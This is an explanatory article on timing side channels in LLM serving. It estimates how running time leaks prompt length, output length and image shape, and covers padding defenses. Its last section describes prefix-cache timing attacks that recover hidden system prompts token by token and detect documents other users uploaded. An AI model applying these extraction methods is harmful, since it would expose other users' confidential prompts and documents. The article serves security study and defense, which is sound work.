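# Timing side channels in transformer attention: what running time reveals about prompt length, structure and topic

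## What is a timing side channel, and how does a transformer spend its time?

A timing side channel is a leak of secret information through the time a computation takes. If the duration depends on the secret, anyone who can measure it gets some evidence about the secret, even when the output goes only to the right person over an encrypted connection. Cryptographers have worried about this since 1996, when Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover whole keys from careful timings of the operations that used them. The causes he listed are ordinary engineering: shortcuts that skip needless steps, conditional branches, data already in a fast cache, and processor instructions that take a variable time. Brumley and Boneh (2003), in *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, showed that the threat extended to general-purpose servers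 by extracting private keys from a web server on their local network.

Services that run large language models also process secrets, such as the medical questions, contracts and source code that people paste into them. Nearly all of these models are transformers, neural networks that relate the words of a text to one another through an operation called attention. The time a transformer needs depends on the text it receives, so its running time could in principle reveal the length of a prompt, whether the system has processed part of it before, which words draw the most attention, or the topic. These kinds of information differ greatly in sensitivity, and they leak, if they leak at all, through different mechanisms.

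### When does running time give away a secret?

*On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022) defines a timing leak in a way that applies to both language models and ciphers. Suppose someone runs a function many times on each of two possible inputs, p and q, and records the running times. The function leaks if the two distributions of times differ statistically. Otherwise, the running time does not help anyone tell p from q.

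The definition compares distributions because running times vary from run to run. A run on p may be slower than a run on q only because the machine was busy. Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues (2024), in *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels*, therefore treat leak detection as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the two distributions are equal. They point out that rejecting this hypothesis is evidence of a leak, but failing to reject it never proves that there is none, since the distributions can differ by an amount too small for the sample to reveal.

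A timing leak may also be of little use to an attacker. *Timing attacks*, a 2022 set of questions and answers for programmers, gives the example of a 256-bit key whose processing time reveals that exactly 139 of its bits are ones. This excludes about 98 percent of the possible keys, but leaves far too many to search.

An attacker can recover an entire password by timing a login check. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) describes a function that compares the lengths of two strings, then compares them letter by letter, and returns as soon as it finds a mismatch. Suppose each comparison takes one unit of time and the password is "oops". The guess "aaa" is refused after one unit, but "aaaa" takes two, so the attacker learns that the password has four letters. The attacker then changes the first letter until "oaaa" takes three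 units, which shows that the first letter is o. In the same way, "ooaa" takes four units and "oopa" takes five, and the attacker finds the last letter when the login succeeds. With a 26-letter alphabet, finding the letters takes at most 104 guesses, while trying every four-letter combination could take 456,976.

Timing leaks occur in real code. In 2017, Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede published dudect, a small tool that tests for them. When they ran it on a password comparison built from a standard C library function, 370,000 measurements gave a test statistic of 1,271. Any value above 5 means a leak is very likely.

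The fix is to compare every letter, even after finding a mismatch. The program accumulates the differences and returns an answer only at the end. Programmers call the result constant-time code. Pornin (2025), in *Constant-Time Code*, defines it as software whose timings don't let anyone infer secret information, "even statistically", and adds that the name is technically wrong because the running time may vary as long as the variation is unrelated to the secret. Whether code qualifies therefore depends on what counts as secret. Intel's repaired comparison no longer leaks the letters, but its running time still depends on the length of the strings, so the password's length leaks unless the caller pads both strings to the same size.

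In practice, constant-time programming requires that neither control flow nor memory-access patterns depend on secrets (Cai, Song and Chen, 2024, *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations*). The ban on secret-dependent branches came first. *SoK* (Billy Bob Brumley, 2026) describes an early formal model that allowed table lookups at secret positions because it assumed that every lookup takes equally long. That assumption held for smartcards but not for processors with caches, where attackers recovered AES and RSA keys from the time difference between fast and slow lookups. The later rule treats every code and data address as public.

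Neural networks can also have timing side channels. Shukla and colleagues found a secret-dependent branch in the PyTorch library's max pooling, a step in image classifiers that keeps the largest number in each small window of the image data. An attacker who could query and time the classifier could predict the class of a user's image from the running time. Adding two lines of code made the step constant-time.

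### What attention computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Attention is the step in a layer at which tokens exchange information. From every token's vector the layer computes three others: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines a weight, and the output is the sum of the values multiplied by their weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote it in one line:

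Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and d is the length of a key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing too large. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one.

In an example with three tokens and d = 4, suppose the third token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the query by each key entry by entry and adding the results gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, whose exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing the exponentials by their total, 11.11, gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is their weighted sum, (0.755, 0.335).

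Suppose a different three-token text has keys that all score 2 before the division. The weights become one third each and the output changes to (0.667, 0.667), but the computation still takes twelve multiplications for the scores, three exponentials, and six multiplications for the weighted sum. Likewise, the token with weight 0.090 in the first text took as much computation as the one with weight 0.665.

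Models that generate text add a mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity and so gives them a weight of zero. A token's key and value therefore depend only on that token and the ones before it. They stay the same as the text grows, so the system can compute them once and store them. Real models also run many copies of the attention operation, called heads, in parallel (Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer). A feed-forward network then processes each token separately and in the same way. Attention is dense if every token reads all earlier tokens and sparse if it reads only a selected subset of them.

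### One request, from the queue to the last token

Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets 200 tokens back. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) fits a simple model of running time to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on one H100 GPU. Each pass through the network takes a fixed 6.68 milliseconds, for work such as loading the weights, plus 0.0201 ms for every token it processes and 0.0000552 ms for every stored token that attention accesses.

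The request first waits in a queue for a time that depends on other users' requests. Once the server admits it, prefill starts, and the model processes all 1,000 prompt tokens in parallel and stores their keys and values for every layer in the KV cache. Based on the fitted numbers, this takes about 26.8 ms (6.68 + 20.1 + 0.06) on an otherwise idle machine. Llama-3.1-8B's cache needs about 128 kilobytes per token, so this prompt occupies roughly 130 megabytes of GPU memory.

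Decode then produces the reply one token at a time. Each step computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, appends the key and value to the cache, and reads the entire cache to compute attention. A step takes about 6.8 ms here, nearly all of it the fixed overhead, and 200 steps take about 1.35 seconds.

An outsider can observe two kinds of delay. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of output. Inter-token latency is the gap between successive output tokens and reflects the speed of decode. Ramani and Tantawi's model gives a time to first token of about 34 ms for the example, because they count the first output token as the product of the first decode step. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, assign it to prefill, as is more usual, but an outsider could not tell which of the two phases produced it.

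Time to first token is the sum of several delays, and an observer can measure only the total. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) notes that a request stuck behind other work has a long time to first token even if the engine processes it quickly once admitted. When a provider runs prefill and decode on separate machines, the total also includes the time to transfer the KV cache between them (*Crossflow*, 2026). A long delay could therefore mean either a long prompt or a busy server, and a short one may mean that the server had already cached part of the prompt.

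Other users' requests also lengthen the inter-token gaps. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), providers of interactive services typically aim for 500 ms to 2 seconds to the first token in chat and 50 to 100 ms per token after that. An idle H100 running a model this small can be far faster, so providers use the slack for batching, which means running many users' tokens through the network in the same pass. By Ramani and Tantawi's formula, adding twenty requests like the example to the same machine increases the average gap from 6.8 to about 10.4 ms. Many servers also cut long prompts into chunks and mix them with other users' decode steps, so two servers with identical queues can have quite different times to first token, as *Mind the Delay* (2026) points out.

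### Who is measuring?

An attacker who is a client of the service has the most control. Yan and Zhang describe a client who can choose the prompts, repeat them as often as they are willing to pay for, and decide when to send them. For their own requests, the client can also measure the time to first token and every gap between tokens after that. The client cannot see other users' prompts, the contents of the KV cache or the GPU's internal behaviour, and can learn about another user only through something they share, either a cache or the machine's capacity.

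Sharing a server's capacity is enough to give a visible signal. In one experiment from *Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* (2026), four sessions were generating text when another request arrived. The scheduler never ran prefill and decode in the same step, so the new request's prefill froze the other four sessions, and the freeze grew with the length of the new prompt. Any of the four users could have seen the freeze in the gaps between their own tokens and learned that someone's prefill had run and roughly how long it took, but not whose it was. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) similarly uses a client's own token gaps as an indicator of how full the server's memory is.

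A network eavesdropper, say on the same Wi-Fi or at an internet provider, measures the victim's own traffic. Encryption hides the text of a streamed reply but not the size and arrival time of each packet, and *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses the sequence of sizes and times to classify prompts by topic. The eavesdropper cannot choose the prompt or ask for it again, and network delays add noise to the gaps between packets. Because the eavesdropper sees packet sizes as well as timings, a successful attack does not necessarily show that timing reveals the topic, let alone that the running time of attention does.

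The remaining observer is a co-tenant, another user's program running on the same GPU or machine. Dunsche and colleagues regard this as the more powerful position, because sharing hardware lets the attacker probe individual cache lines, the small blocks in which a cache holds data. But OpenSSL, a major cryptographic library, removed co-located attackers from its security model in 2019.

A co-tenant usually cannot time the victim's computation directly, because it cannot tell when the victim's attention step begins or ends. Instead, it times its own operations and infers the victim's activity from contention. In Prime+Probe, which Brumley traces to attacks on AES, the spy fills part of a cache with its own data, waits while the victim runs, and then times how long its data takes to read back. A slow read means that something, probably the victim, evicted the data, and the position of the slow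 read indicates which addresses the victim used. Execution units can serve in place of a cache. In the PortSmash attack, the spy worked out which branch a victim had taken from the slowdown of its own instructions on a shared processor core.

Attackers have also targeted shared GPUs. Shukla and colleagues cite two attacks, by Naghibijouybari and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, that extracted the design of another user's neural network from GPU side channels. Because a network's design is fixed while a prompt changes with every request, a spy trying to recover a prompt has far fewer chances to average out errors.

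### Work, addresses and weights

Intel advises that constant-time code keep its running time, sequence of instructions and sequence of data accesses independent of secrets. For attention, the most useful distinction is between the amount of work, the memory addresses accessed and the attention weights themselves.

The amount of work a transformer does depends on how many tokens it processes and how many cached tokens it reads, just as the password check's work depends on how many letters it compares. The transformer's work varies with the length of the prompt, and the time it takes adds up to milliseconds, so even a distant client may be able to measure it.

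Two prompts can require the same amount of work but read different memory addresses. Intel gives the example of the AES lookup table, which is 256 bytes long and spans four cache lines on most processors. Every lookup is one read, but an attacker who learns which of the four lines was read gains two bits of information about a secret round key. The equivalent in a transformer would be a system that reads some blocks of the KV cache and skips others depending on the prompt's content.

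Attention weights, like the 0.665 and the 0.333 in the example above, can affect running time only through some mechanism that depends on their values. This could be a branch, as in the max pooling code, or an instruction whose speed depends on its operands. Brumley mentions older ARM chips on which a multiplication took between two and five clock cycles, depending on how many leading zero bytes a number had. Values can also affect timing more subtly, through power consumption. Some processors adjust their clock frequency to the power they draw, which depends on the data, so *I'm writing software. What can I do to protect against timing attacks?* (2022) recommends fixing the frequency.

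The formula for dense attention has no branches that depend on the attention weights and no memory addresses computed from them. Every earlier token is read and multiplied, however small its weight, so running time should reveal little about the weights, apart from small effects of operand values and power. That changes when a system uses attention scores to decide which tokens to read, because the scores can then affect which memory addresses it accesses.

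## Does response time reveal how long a prompt is?

A longer prompt takes longer to process, regardless of its content. An observer can estimate the prompt's length from that time, with a precision that depends on how much time each extra token adds and how noisy the measurement is. Counting the operations gives a good estimate of the time added per token.

### The cost of one more prompt token

A model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has roughly the proportions of Llama-3.1-8B. During prefill, it applies nearly all its weights to every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight. This takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so this part of the work grows in proportion to the prompt's length, n.

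Attention adds work for every pair of tokens. In each layer, matching one token's query with another's key takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, counting all the heads together. Adding the weighted value to the output takes the same again. One pair therefore costs 16,384 operations in a layer and about 524,000 in all 32 layers. Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so there are about n²/2 pairs, provided that the software skips the masked ones. The total is

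operations ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ · n + 2.6 × 10⁵ · n²

The linear and attention terms are equal at about 61,000 tokens. Attention is only about 13% of the linear term at 8,000 tokens, and less than 2% at 1,000. *CascadeInfer* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, with constant, linear and quadratic terms, to predict prefill times when distributing requests among servers.

Most prompts are well below the crossing point. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a trace of 6.1 billion requests to a commercial service. The totals give an average of about 5,800 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request, though an average can hide a minority of very long prompts. At 5,800 tokens, attention adds about 10% to the linear computation. The length of an ordinary prompt therefore leaks mostly through the time spent multiplying by the model's weights, and it would leak almost as much if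 attention took no time.

If a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, each extra token in a short prompt adds 0.04 ms, so a timing error of 5 ms puts the estimated length off by about 125 tokens. The same timing error matters more on faster hardware. Ramani and Tantawi fitted a figure of 0.0201 ms per token to an H100, which implies about 800 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 5 ms corresponds to about 250 tokens.

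If a prompt is equally likely to have any length up to 8,000 tokens, knowing its exact length gives 13 bits of information. One timing measurement with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 125 tokens gives about 4 bits, enough to tell a short question from a pasted report but not to distinguish two questions of similar length.

Long prompts are easier to measure in one respect, because each new token must attend to all the earlier ones and so adds more time. At 61,000 tokens, the next token adds about 0.12 ms on the slower GPU, three times as much as in a short prompt, so 5 ms of noise corresponds to only about 40 tokens. But the noise may not stay at 5 ms, since longer computations also tend to vary more.

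### What decode adds

Prompt length also affects the gaps between output tokens, because every decode step reads the whole KV cache. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B stores a key and a value for each of eight heads in each of 32 layers. Each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers, so the total is 128 KiB per token. An H100 can read this much in about 0.00004 ms at its peak memory speed, and Ramani and Tantawi's fitted value is 0.000055 ms per token.

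A thousand extra prompt tokens therefore lengthen each gap between output tokens by only about 0.055 ms, when a step already takes about 6.7 ms. But this delay recurs at every step, so after about 360 output tokens, one extra prompt token has added as much time to decode as it did to prefill.

The number of output tokens affects total response time far more than the number of prompt tokens does. Each output token adds a decoding step, and a step of 6.7 ms takes as long as prefilling more than 300 prompt tokens. Someone who knows only when the complete answer arrived therefore learns mainly how long the answer was. To learn about the prompt, they need to see when the first token appeared or know the answer's length from another source.

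Attention takes up a larger share of decode time on a busy server. Yuan and colleagues ran Llama-3.2-3B on an H100 with sequences of 1,000 tokens. Attention accounted for 14% of the latency with a single request and 81% with a batch of 250. The server loads the weights once for the whole batch but reads each request's cache separately. In this model the cache takes 112 KiB per token, so 250 sequences occupy about 29 GB, against 6.4 GB of weights. If reading each byte takes equally long, attention should account for 82% of the time, close to the 81% measured.

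The 14% needs a different explanation, because a single sequence's cache is less than 2% of the size of the weights. The share was also 14% for a sequence of only 200 tokens. Most of it is probably a fixed cost of running the attention step, which tells an observer nothing about length. At a batch of 250 the time does depend strongly on length, but on the combined length of everybody's context. (It also depends on the mix: combining short and long requests made the attention step up to 2.1 times slower, even when the total number of tokens stayed the same.)

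### Measurements with known lengths

The formula holds up well on a commercial service. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, wanted to estimate energy use, and so they varied input and output length independently. They sent prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens to Mistral-Small-2603 through Mistral's own interface and stopped the answers at 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 tokens. Every prompt began with a random string, which kept the server from reusing work it had done for an earlier prompt. They also pinged the server every second and subtracted the network delay. With I input tokens and O output tokens, their fit in milliseconds was

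time ≈ 92 + 0.018 · I + 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ · I² + 6.71 · O + 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ · I · O

The linear and quadratic input terms are equal at about 67,000 tokens, which is close to the worked example's 61,000, though partly by luck. For Mistral-Small-2603, which uses 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token, the terms were equal at about 28,000 tokens when the researchers ran it on their own two H200 GPUs. This length depends on the hardware and software as well as the model, so an attacker would have to calibrate on the service they want to attack.

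The fit accounted for nearly 99% of the variation in response time (R² = 0.987). But the lengths covered a twentyfold range, so a formula could explain most of the variation and still give an attacker an estimate that is wrong by thousands of tokens for a particular prompt. Krupp and colleagues also removed outliers before fitting, and an attacker who has timed a single request can't know whether it is an outlier. The estimate also depends on the answer's length. For a prompt of 20,000 tokens and an answer of 500, the formula predicts about four seconds. Miscounting the answer by one token shifts the estimated prompt length by about 200 tokens.

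Time to first token avoids that problem, but it still includes time spent in the queue. Ramani and Tantawi's model takes the average lengths and the load as inputs, yet its prediction of the mean time to first token for Llama-3.1-8B was off by about 14%, with the traffic generator on the same machine as the server. Someone who inverted the model to estimate a prompt's length would start with an error of roughly that size.

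*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tackles the reverse problem, using prompts of known length and the time to first token to estimate how many layers a model has. It assumes that the time grows with layers × length² × width. The estimates were wrong by about 50% on average for models of at least 3 billion parameters, and often by more than 100% for smaller ones, probably because the quadratic cost did not yet dominate. The Qwen 3.5 models needed a different slope from the rest. So the time rises with length as expected, but an attacker who wanted to infer the length would first have to know which model was running.

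*Tool Waiting and Re-arrival in Compile-Time-Static LLM Serving* describes an experiment closer to what an attacker would want to do, in which one request's prefill froze four other sessions. The injected prompt had 500, 2,000 or 6,000 tokens, none of them in the cache, and the request produced a single output token, so almost nothing varied except input length. The 2,000-token prompt lengthened a gap in the other sessions from about 12 ms to about 373 ms, or roughly 0.18 ms per injected token. At that rate, 5 ms of noise would change the length estimate by fewer than 30 tokens. But the researchers made only nine injections and chose their lengths and timing. They were studying performance and did not try to estimate an unknown length.

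No published attack appears to have used timing to recover the length of an unknown text prompt separately from the length of the answer. The closest attacks recover the output length, the combined length of prompt and answer, or the size of an image.

### Attacks that recover output length

*Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) showed early on why output length is useful to an attacker. The attacker is a network eavesdropper who sees the sizes of the encrypted request and response and the time between them. The correlation between response time and number of output tokens was at least 0.987 on a local machine that handled one request at a time, but 0.37 on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main commercial model.

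An observer can infer the target language of a translation from the number of output tokens because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split some languages more finely than others. Dividing the size of the response by the time gives a rough measure of bytes per token. Zhang and colleagues placed the client in Ohio and the server in Oregon, used 50 requests for each guess, and identified the language with an average precision of 76% to 83% in three translation models. The guesses were right every time for Chinese and Russian, but Spanish and Portuguese were harder to distinguish from related languages. The attack depended on seeing many requests in the same language. Even with exact token counts instead of timings, the success rate from one request was 48% on one of the models.

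They also attacked classifiers that give a label and then explain it. If explanations for one label tend to be longer, an attacker can infer the label from the response time. On GPT-4o this worked about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the prompts contained examples that exaggerated the difference in length. The attacker also sent their own requests to track how busy the service was. In both attacks the secret is a property of the task or its answer, and the attacker already knows the prompt's length, at least in bytes, from the size of the encrypted request.

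Packet size alone can be quite revealing. *OTRO* (2026), a design for hiding a tokenizer's memory accesses, calculates how much an observer learns from a prompt's length in bytes. Identifying one prompt in the test collection takes 14.29 bits of information, and the byte length supplies 8.75 of them. The remaining 5.54 bits correspond to a choice among about 47 equally likely candidates, or only about two for prompts of more than 500 bytes. The observer can narrow the choice this far because they have a list of possible prompts and an exact length. An eavesdropper who can read the packet size has little reason to estimate the length from noisy timing. Timing is more useful to a co-tenant or another client, who never sees the packets.

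*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack, in which the spy and the victim have separate GPUs in the same server but both GPUs reach its main memory through the same controller. The spy repeatedly reads its own memory and times the reads. When the victim's model writes data to main memory as it generates text, the spy's reads slow down, and the length of the slow period indicates how many tokens the model produced.

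The spy recovered only the output length. After training on one victim process, it achieved a rank correlation of 0.99 on a new one when the researchers controlled the output lengths. A rank correlation of 1 means that the spy ordered the answers correctly by length, without necessarily determining the number of tokens in each. When the model stopped on its own or reached a 256-token limit, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. These figures exclude runs where the spy could not detect where one answer ended and the next began. Across three of the larger models, the attack worked from start to finish on six of nine new processes.

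Song and colleagues also used this signal to try to detect whether the model had refused a request, which would reveal that the model treated the request as against its rules. The attack needs refusals to be shorter than other answers, and its accuracy varied by model. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on refusals and on ordinary answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.955 on a small Qwen model. On a larger one, it scored 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run failed. It gave no reliable results on Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length, so there was no difference to detect.

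The leak also appeared only when the victim kept part of its data in main memory, either because the model was too large for its GPU or for some other reason, and data moved steadily between main memory and the GPU. It did not appear with vLLM and LMCache, a common production combination that transfers data in bursts. Requests also had to be at least a couple of seconds apart. For sorting answers into just short, medium and long, a simple measure of how busy the victim was worked as well on most models.

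### A sum of input and output

The attack in *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) recovers the total number of input and output tokens, although the paper presents it as estimating prompt length. It runs on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU and automatically moves frequently used data from main memory to the GPU. The spy and the victim have separate partitions of the GPU, which are supposed to isolate them, but both partitions depend on the same driver to move data. The spy can therefore time its own data transfers to detect when the victim is keeping the driver busy.

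The victim ran Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on 20 prompts with a batch size of 1. The spy looked for the characteristic disturbance at the end of the victim's run, and a linear regression estimated the number of tokens from its position. On held-out recordings, the R² was 0.92 and the mean error was 4.6 tokens.

The error of 4.6 tokens doesn't show how well the spy could estimate the prompt's length alone. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the signal mainly to decode, where each token takes a separate step. Prefilling a few extra tokens in a model this small takes a tiny fraction of that time. The total token count followed the running time closely, probably because the input lengths either varied little or rose with the output lengths.

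The conditions also favoured the attack. The spy already knew which model was running, though in a separate test it could identify the model among 20 candidates with about 94% accuracy. The recordings run from the launch of a GPU process to its shutdown, so the victim apparently restarted for each prompt, whereas a production server keeps its model loaded. NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't regard the leak as a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other don't share the chip-to-chip link. The researchers answer that the attack doesn't require a shared link.

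To separate the prompt from the answer, a spy would have to find when prefill ends. This is possible at least when the model runs on a CPU. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a spy that watches a shared cache. It sees a dense burst of activity during prefill, when the model looks up all the prompt's tokens together, then isolated events during decode. The spy identifies prefill by a run of at least four events less than a millisecond apart, and takes the first longer gap as the start of decode. The boundary would be much harder to see on a GPU that is processing several users' requests in the same pass.

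### The size of an image

The clearest case of timing revealing an input's size involves images. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied vision-language models, which accept images along with text, running on a desktop computer. Some of these models cut an image into a grid that suits its proportions and add a smaller copy of the whole image. A portrait image becomes three pieces (two from the grid plus the smaller copy), and a square image becomes five (four plus the smaller copy).

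On an Intel processor, the model LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds to process a portrait image and about 110 seconds to process a square one. The two sets of times did not overlap, so any program on the machine that could measure how long the processor stayed busy could always tell the shapes apart. On a faster AMD processor, the times were 18 and 29 seconds. An older model that resizes every image to the same square took nearly the same time for all of them, which confirms that the leak came from LLaVA-NeXT splitting images into a variable number of pieces.

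Hadad and Guri also compared images of the same shape but different content. Random noise took 107.4 seconds on average, text documents 107.6 and X-rays 110.5. These differences of less than 3% were too small to distinguish from normal variation in running time, so time alone revealed the amount of work but almost nothing about what the image showed. To guess the content, the attack also had to count cache misses, and it succeeded only on the Intel machine, with 84% accuracy over four categories.

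The operation count predicts this sort of leak, but the conditions here were very easy. There were only two possible answers, and their running times differed by about a minute. A text prompt can have thousands of possible lengths, with running times on a fast GPU only a few hundredths of a millisecond apart.

### Padding the length

A service can hide a prompt's length by adding dummy tokens so that all prompts within a range of lengths take the same amount of work. Wider ranges leak less but waste more computation. The 2018 paper *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* proposes a compromise for files, called Padmé, which works equally well for token counts. Padmé rounds the length up so that a certain number of its last binary digits are zero. It rounds long files more coarsely than short ones, and the overhead never exceeds about 11%, while rounding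 up to a power of two can nearly double a file's size.

Suppose a service accepts up to 8,192 tokens and every length is equally likely. The table shows how much information an observer gains from learning the exact padded length, and how many extra tokens the service must process.

| Padding rule | Bits leaked | Extra tokens overall | A 1,100-token prompt becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0% | 1,100 |
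| Padmé | about 6 | 2% | 1,152 |
| Next multiple of 1,024 | 3 | 12.5% | 2,048 |
| Next power of two | about 2 | 33% | 2,048 |
| Always 8,192 | 0 | 100% | 8,192 |

On the GPU in the worked example, prefill of the 1,100-token prompt takes about 45 ms without padding, about 84 ms when padded to 2,048 tokens, and about 370 ms when padded to 8,192. If most prompts are short, as they are on many services, padding to 8,192 tokens adds far more overhead than the 100% in the table.

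Padmé leaks about 6 bits in this example, more than the 4 bits an attacker would get from one unpadded measurement with 5 ms of noise. It can still help against an attacker who times the same prompt repeatedly, because averaging removes the noise but not the padding. The wider ranges protect even a single measurement.

Padding the computation itself can add a lot of running time. Hadad and Guri calculate that making the image model do the same work for every shape would slow down portrait images by 126%. For output length, Zhang and colleagues considered delaying faster translations to match the slowest language. The average delay was 93% for one model, whose tokenizer needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, and about 13% for the other two. Holding back a finished answer uses no extra computation, but it hides the timing only from clients and eavesdroppers, because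 a co-tenant can still detect when the work stopped.

Padding the prompt does not hide the number of output tokens, and it does little against an eavesdropper if the encrypted request still has its original size. Similarly, *OTRO* calculates that coarser padding of the tokenizer's memory accesses left the total leak almost unchanged, at 8.75 to 8.79 bits, because the prompt's length in bytes was still visible.

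## Can timing show which parts of a prompt have been processed before?

Prompt length affects running time because the model normally has to process every token. A prefix cache reduces this work by storing the keys and values from earlier requests. When a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an old one, the model skips prefill for the shared part, and the first output token arrives sooner. If all customers share the cache, one customer can time their own prompt to learn whether another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

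### How a prefix cache finds a match

Because later tokens don't affect a token's key and value, two prompts that share their first 1,000 tokens produce the same keys and values for those tokens. But a different first token changes the keys and values of the tokens after it. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps", which can share cached keys and values with "The quick brown fox runs" but not with "A quick brown fox jumps".

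The inference engine vLLM cuts a prompt into blocks and labels each one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the rule for blocks of B tokens:

h₀ = H(first B tokens), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

Each fingerprint includes the previous one, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. The engine reuses the longest matching run of whole blocks from the start of the prompt. SGLang, another engine, keeps prefixes in a tree and can match them token by token. In both engines, a match depends on the text, not on who sent it.

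Reusing a stored token takes far less time than processing it again. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU needs about 0.045 ms to process a prompt token, but only 0.00035 ms to load its stored key and value. The time saved is therefore almost proportional to the number of matching tokens.

Suppose a 2,000-token prompt reaches an idle server that has already cached its first 1,500 tokens. By Ramani and Tantawi's figures for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, prefill would take about 47 ms without the cache. With the cache, the model would process only the last 500 tokens, which would take about 17 ms. If only the first 1,000 tokens matched, prefill would take about 27 ms. An engine with 16-token blocks would reuse only 1,488 of the 1,500 matching tokens, and processing the other 12 would add about a quarter of a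 millisecond.

### What a hit reveals

The client knows the text and length of their own prompt, so they can conclude from a time of 17 ms instead of 47 ms that the server has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. How recently depends on how long the provider keeps its cache. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists lifetimes from five minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek.

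The time also shows roughly where the two prompts start to differ. With 5 ms of noise, the estimate is off by about 250 tokens, so one measurement can distinguish a match of 1,500 tokens from no match, but not from a match of 1,501. The time doesn't reveal who sent the other prompt or what they wrote after that point.

The time saved by a cache hit doesn't reveal the attention weights, because the lookup only compares tokens. A hit on a 1,500-token beginning would save the same 30 ms whether the model put nearly all its attention on the first token or spread it evenly.

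Repeating the measurement is difficult because the server also caches the client's own guess. A second attempt may be fast only because the client already sent the same guess in the first.

### Recovering a prompt step by step

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's text can guess it one piece at a time, like the password in the earlier login example, which was revealed letter by letter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token beginnings. But if timing confirms each token separately, 320,000 guesses are enough, and using a language model to predict likely continuations can reduce the number much further.

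Song, Pang and colleagues tested this on SGLang over a local network. They tried to recover system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before each user's message. For one large Llama model, they recognised 88% of correct tokens from a single timing and wrongly accepted 10% of incorrect ones. With ten timings, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%. They compared each guess with a prompt that was certain to miss the cache, to cancel out changes in the server's speed. They needed 5.57 guesses per recovered token, or about 111 requests, because each guess took ten timings of its own and ten of the comparison prompt.

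The 89% success rate applies to individual tokens, not to whole prompts. Of the 200 secret prompts, the 100 on which the attack did best yielded an average of 11.6 tokens each, and the longest recovered piece was 81 tokens. The main obstacle was the model that proposed continuations, which often failed to suggest the right token within 80 attempts. That model was trained on prompts from the same collection as the secret ones, so an attacker would probably do worse on an unusual prompt.

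Gu and colleagues could not turn the idea into a practical attack on commercial services. In preliminary experiments they couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and a single wrong token makes every later guess miss the cache. They also criticised the early version of Song, Pang and colleagues' attack because it ran without network delay and had to clear the cache explicitly between measurements. The revised attack pushes old entries out by sending unrelated requests, which an ordinary client can do. It still runs on a local network.

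Recognising a known document is much easier because a hit saves thousands of tokens of work instead of one, which makes the timing signal much larger. Song, Pang and colleagues built a summarising application on DeepSeek's commercial service, and all the application's users shared one DeepSeek account. An attacker with 200 documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, tried to tell which ones another user had uploaded. The attack found 89% of the uploaded documents and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. The attacker must already have the document, but even the fact that a law firm is reading a particular contract may be confidential.

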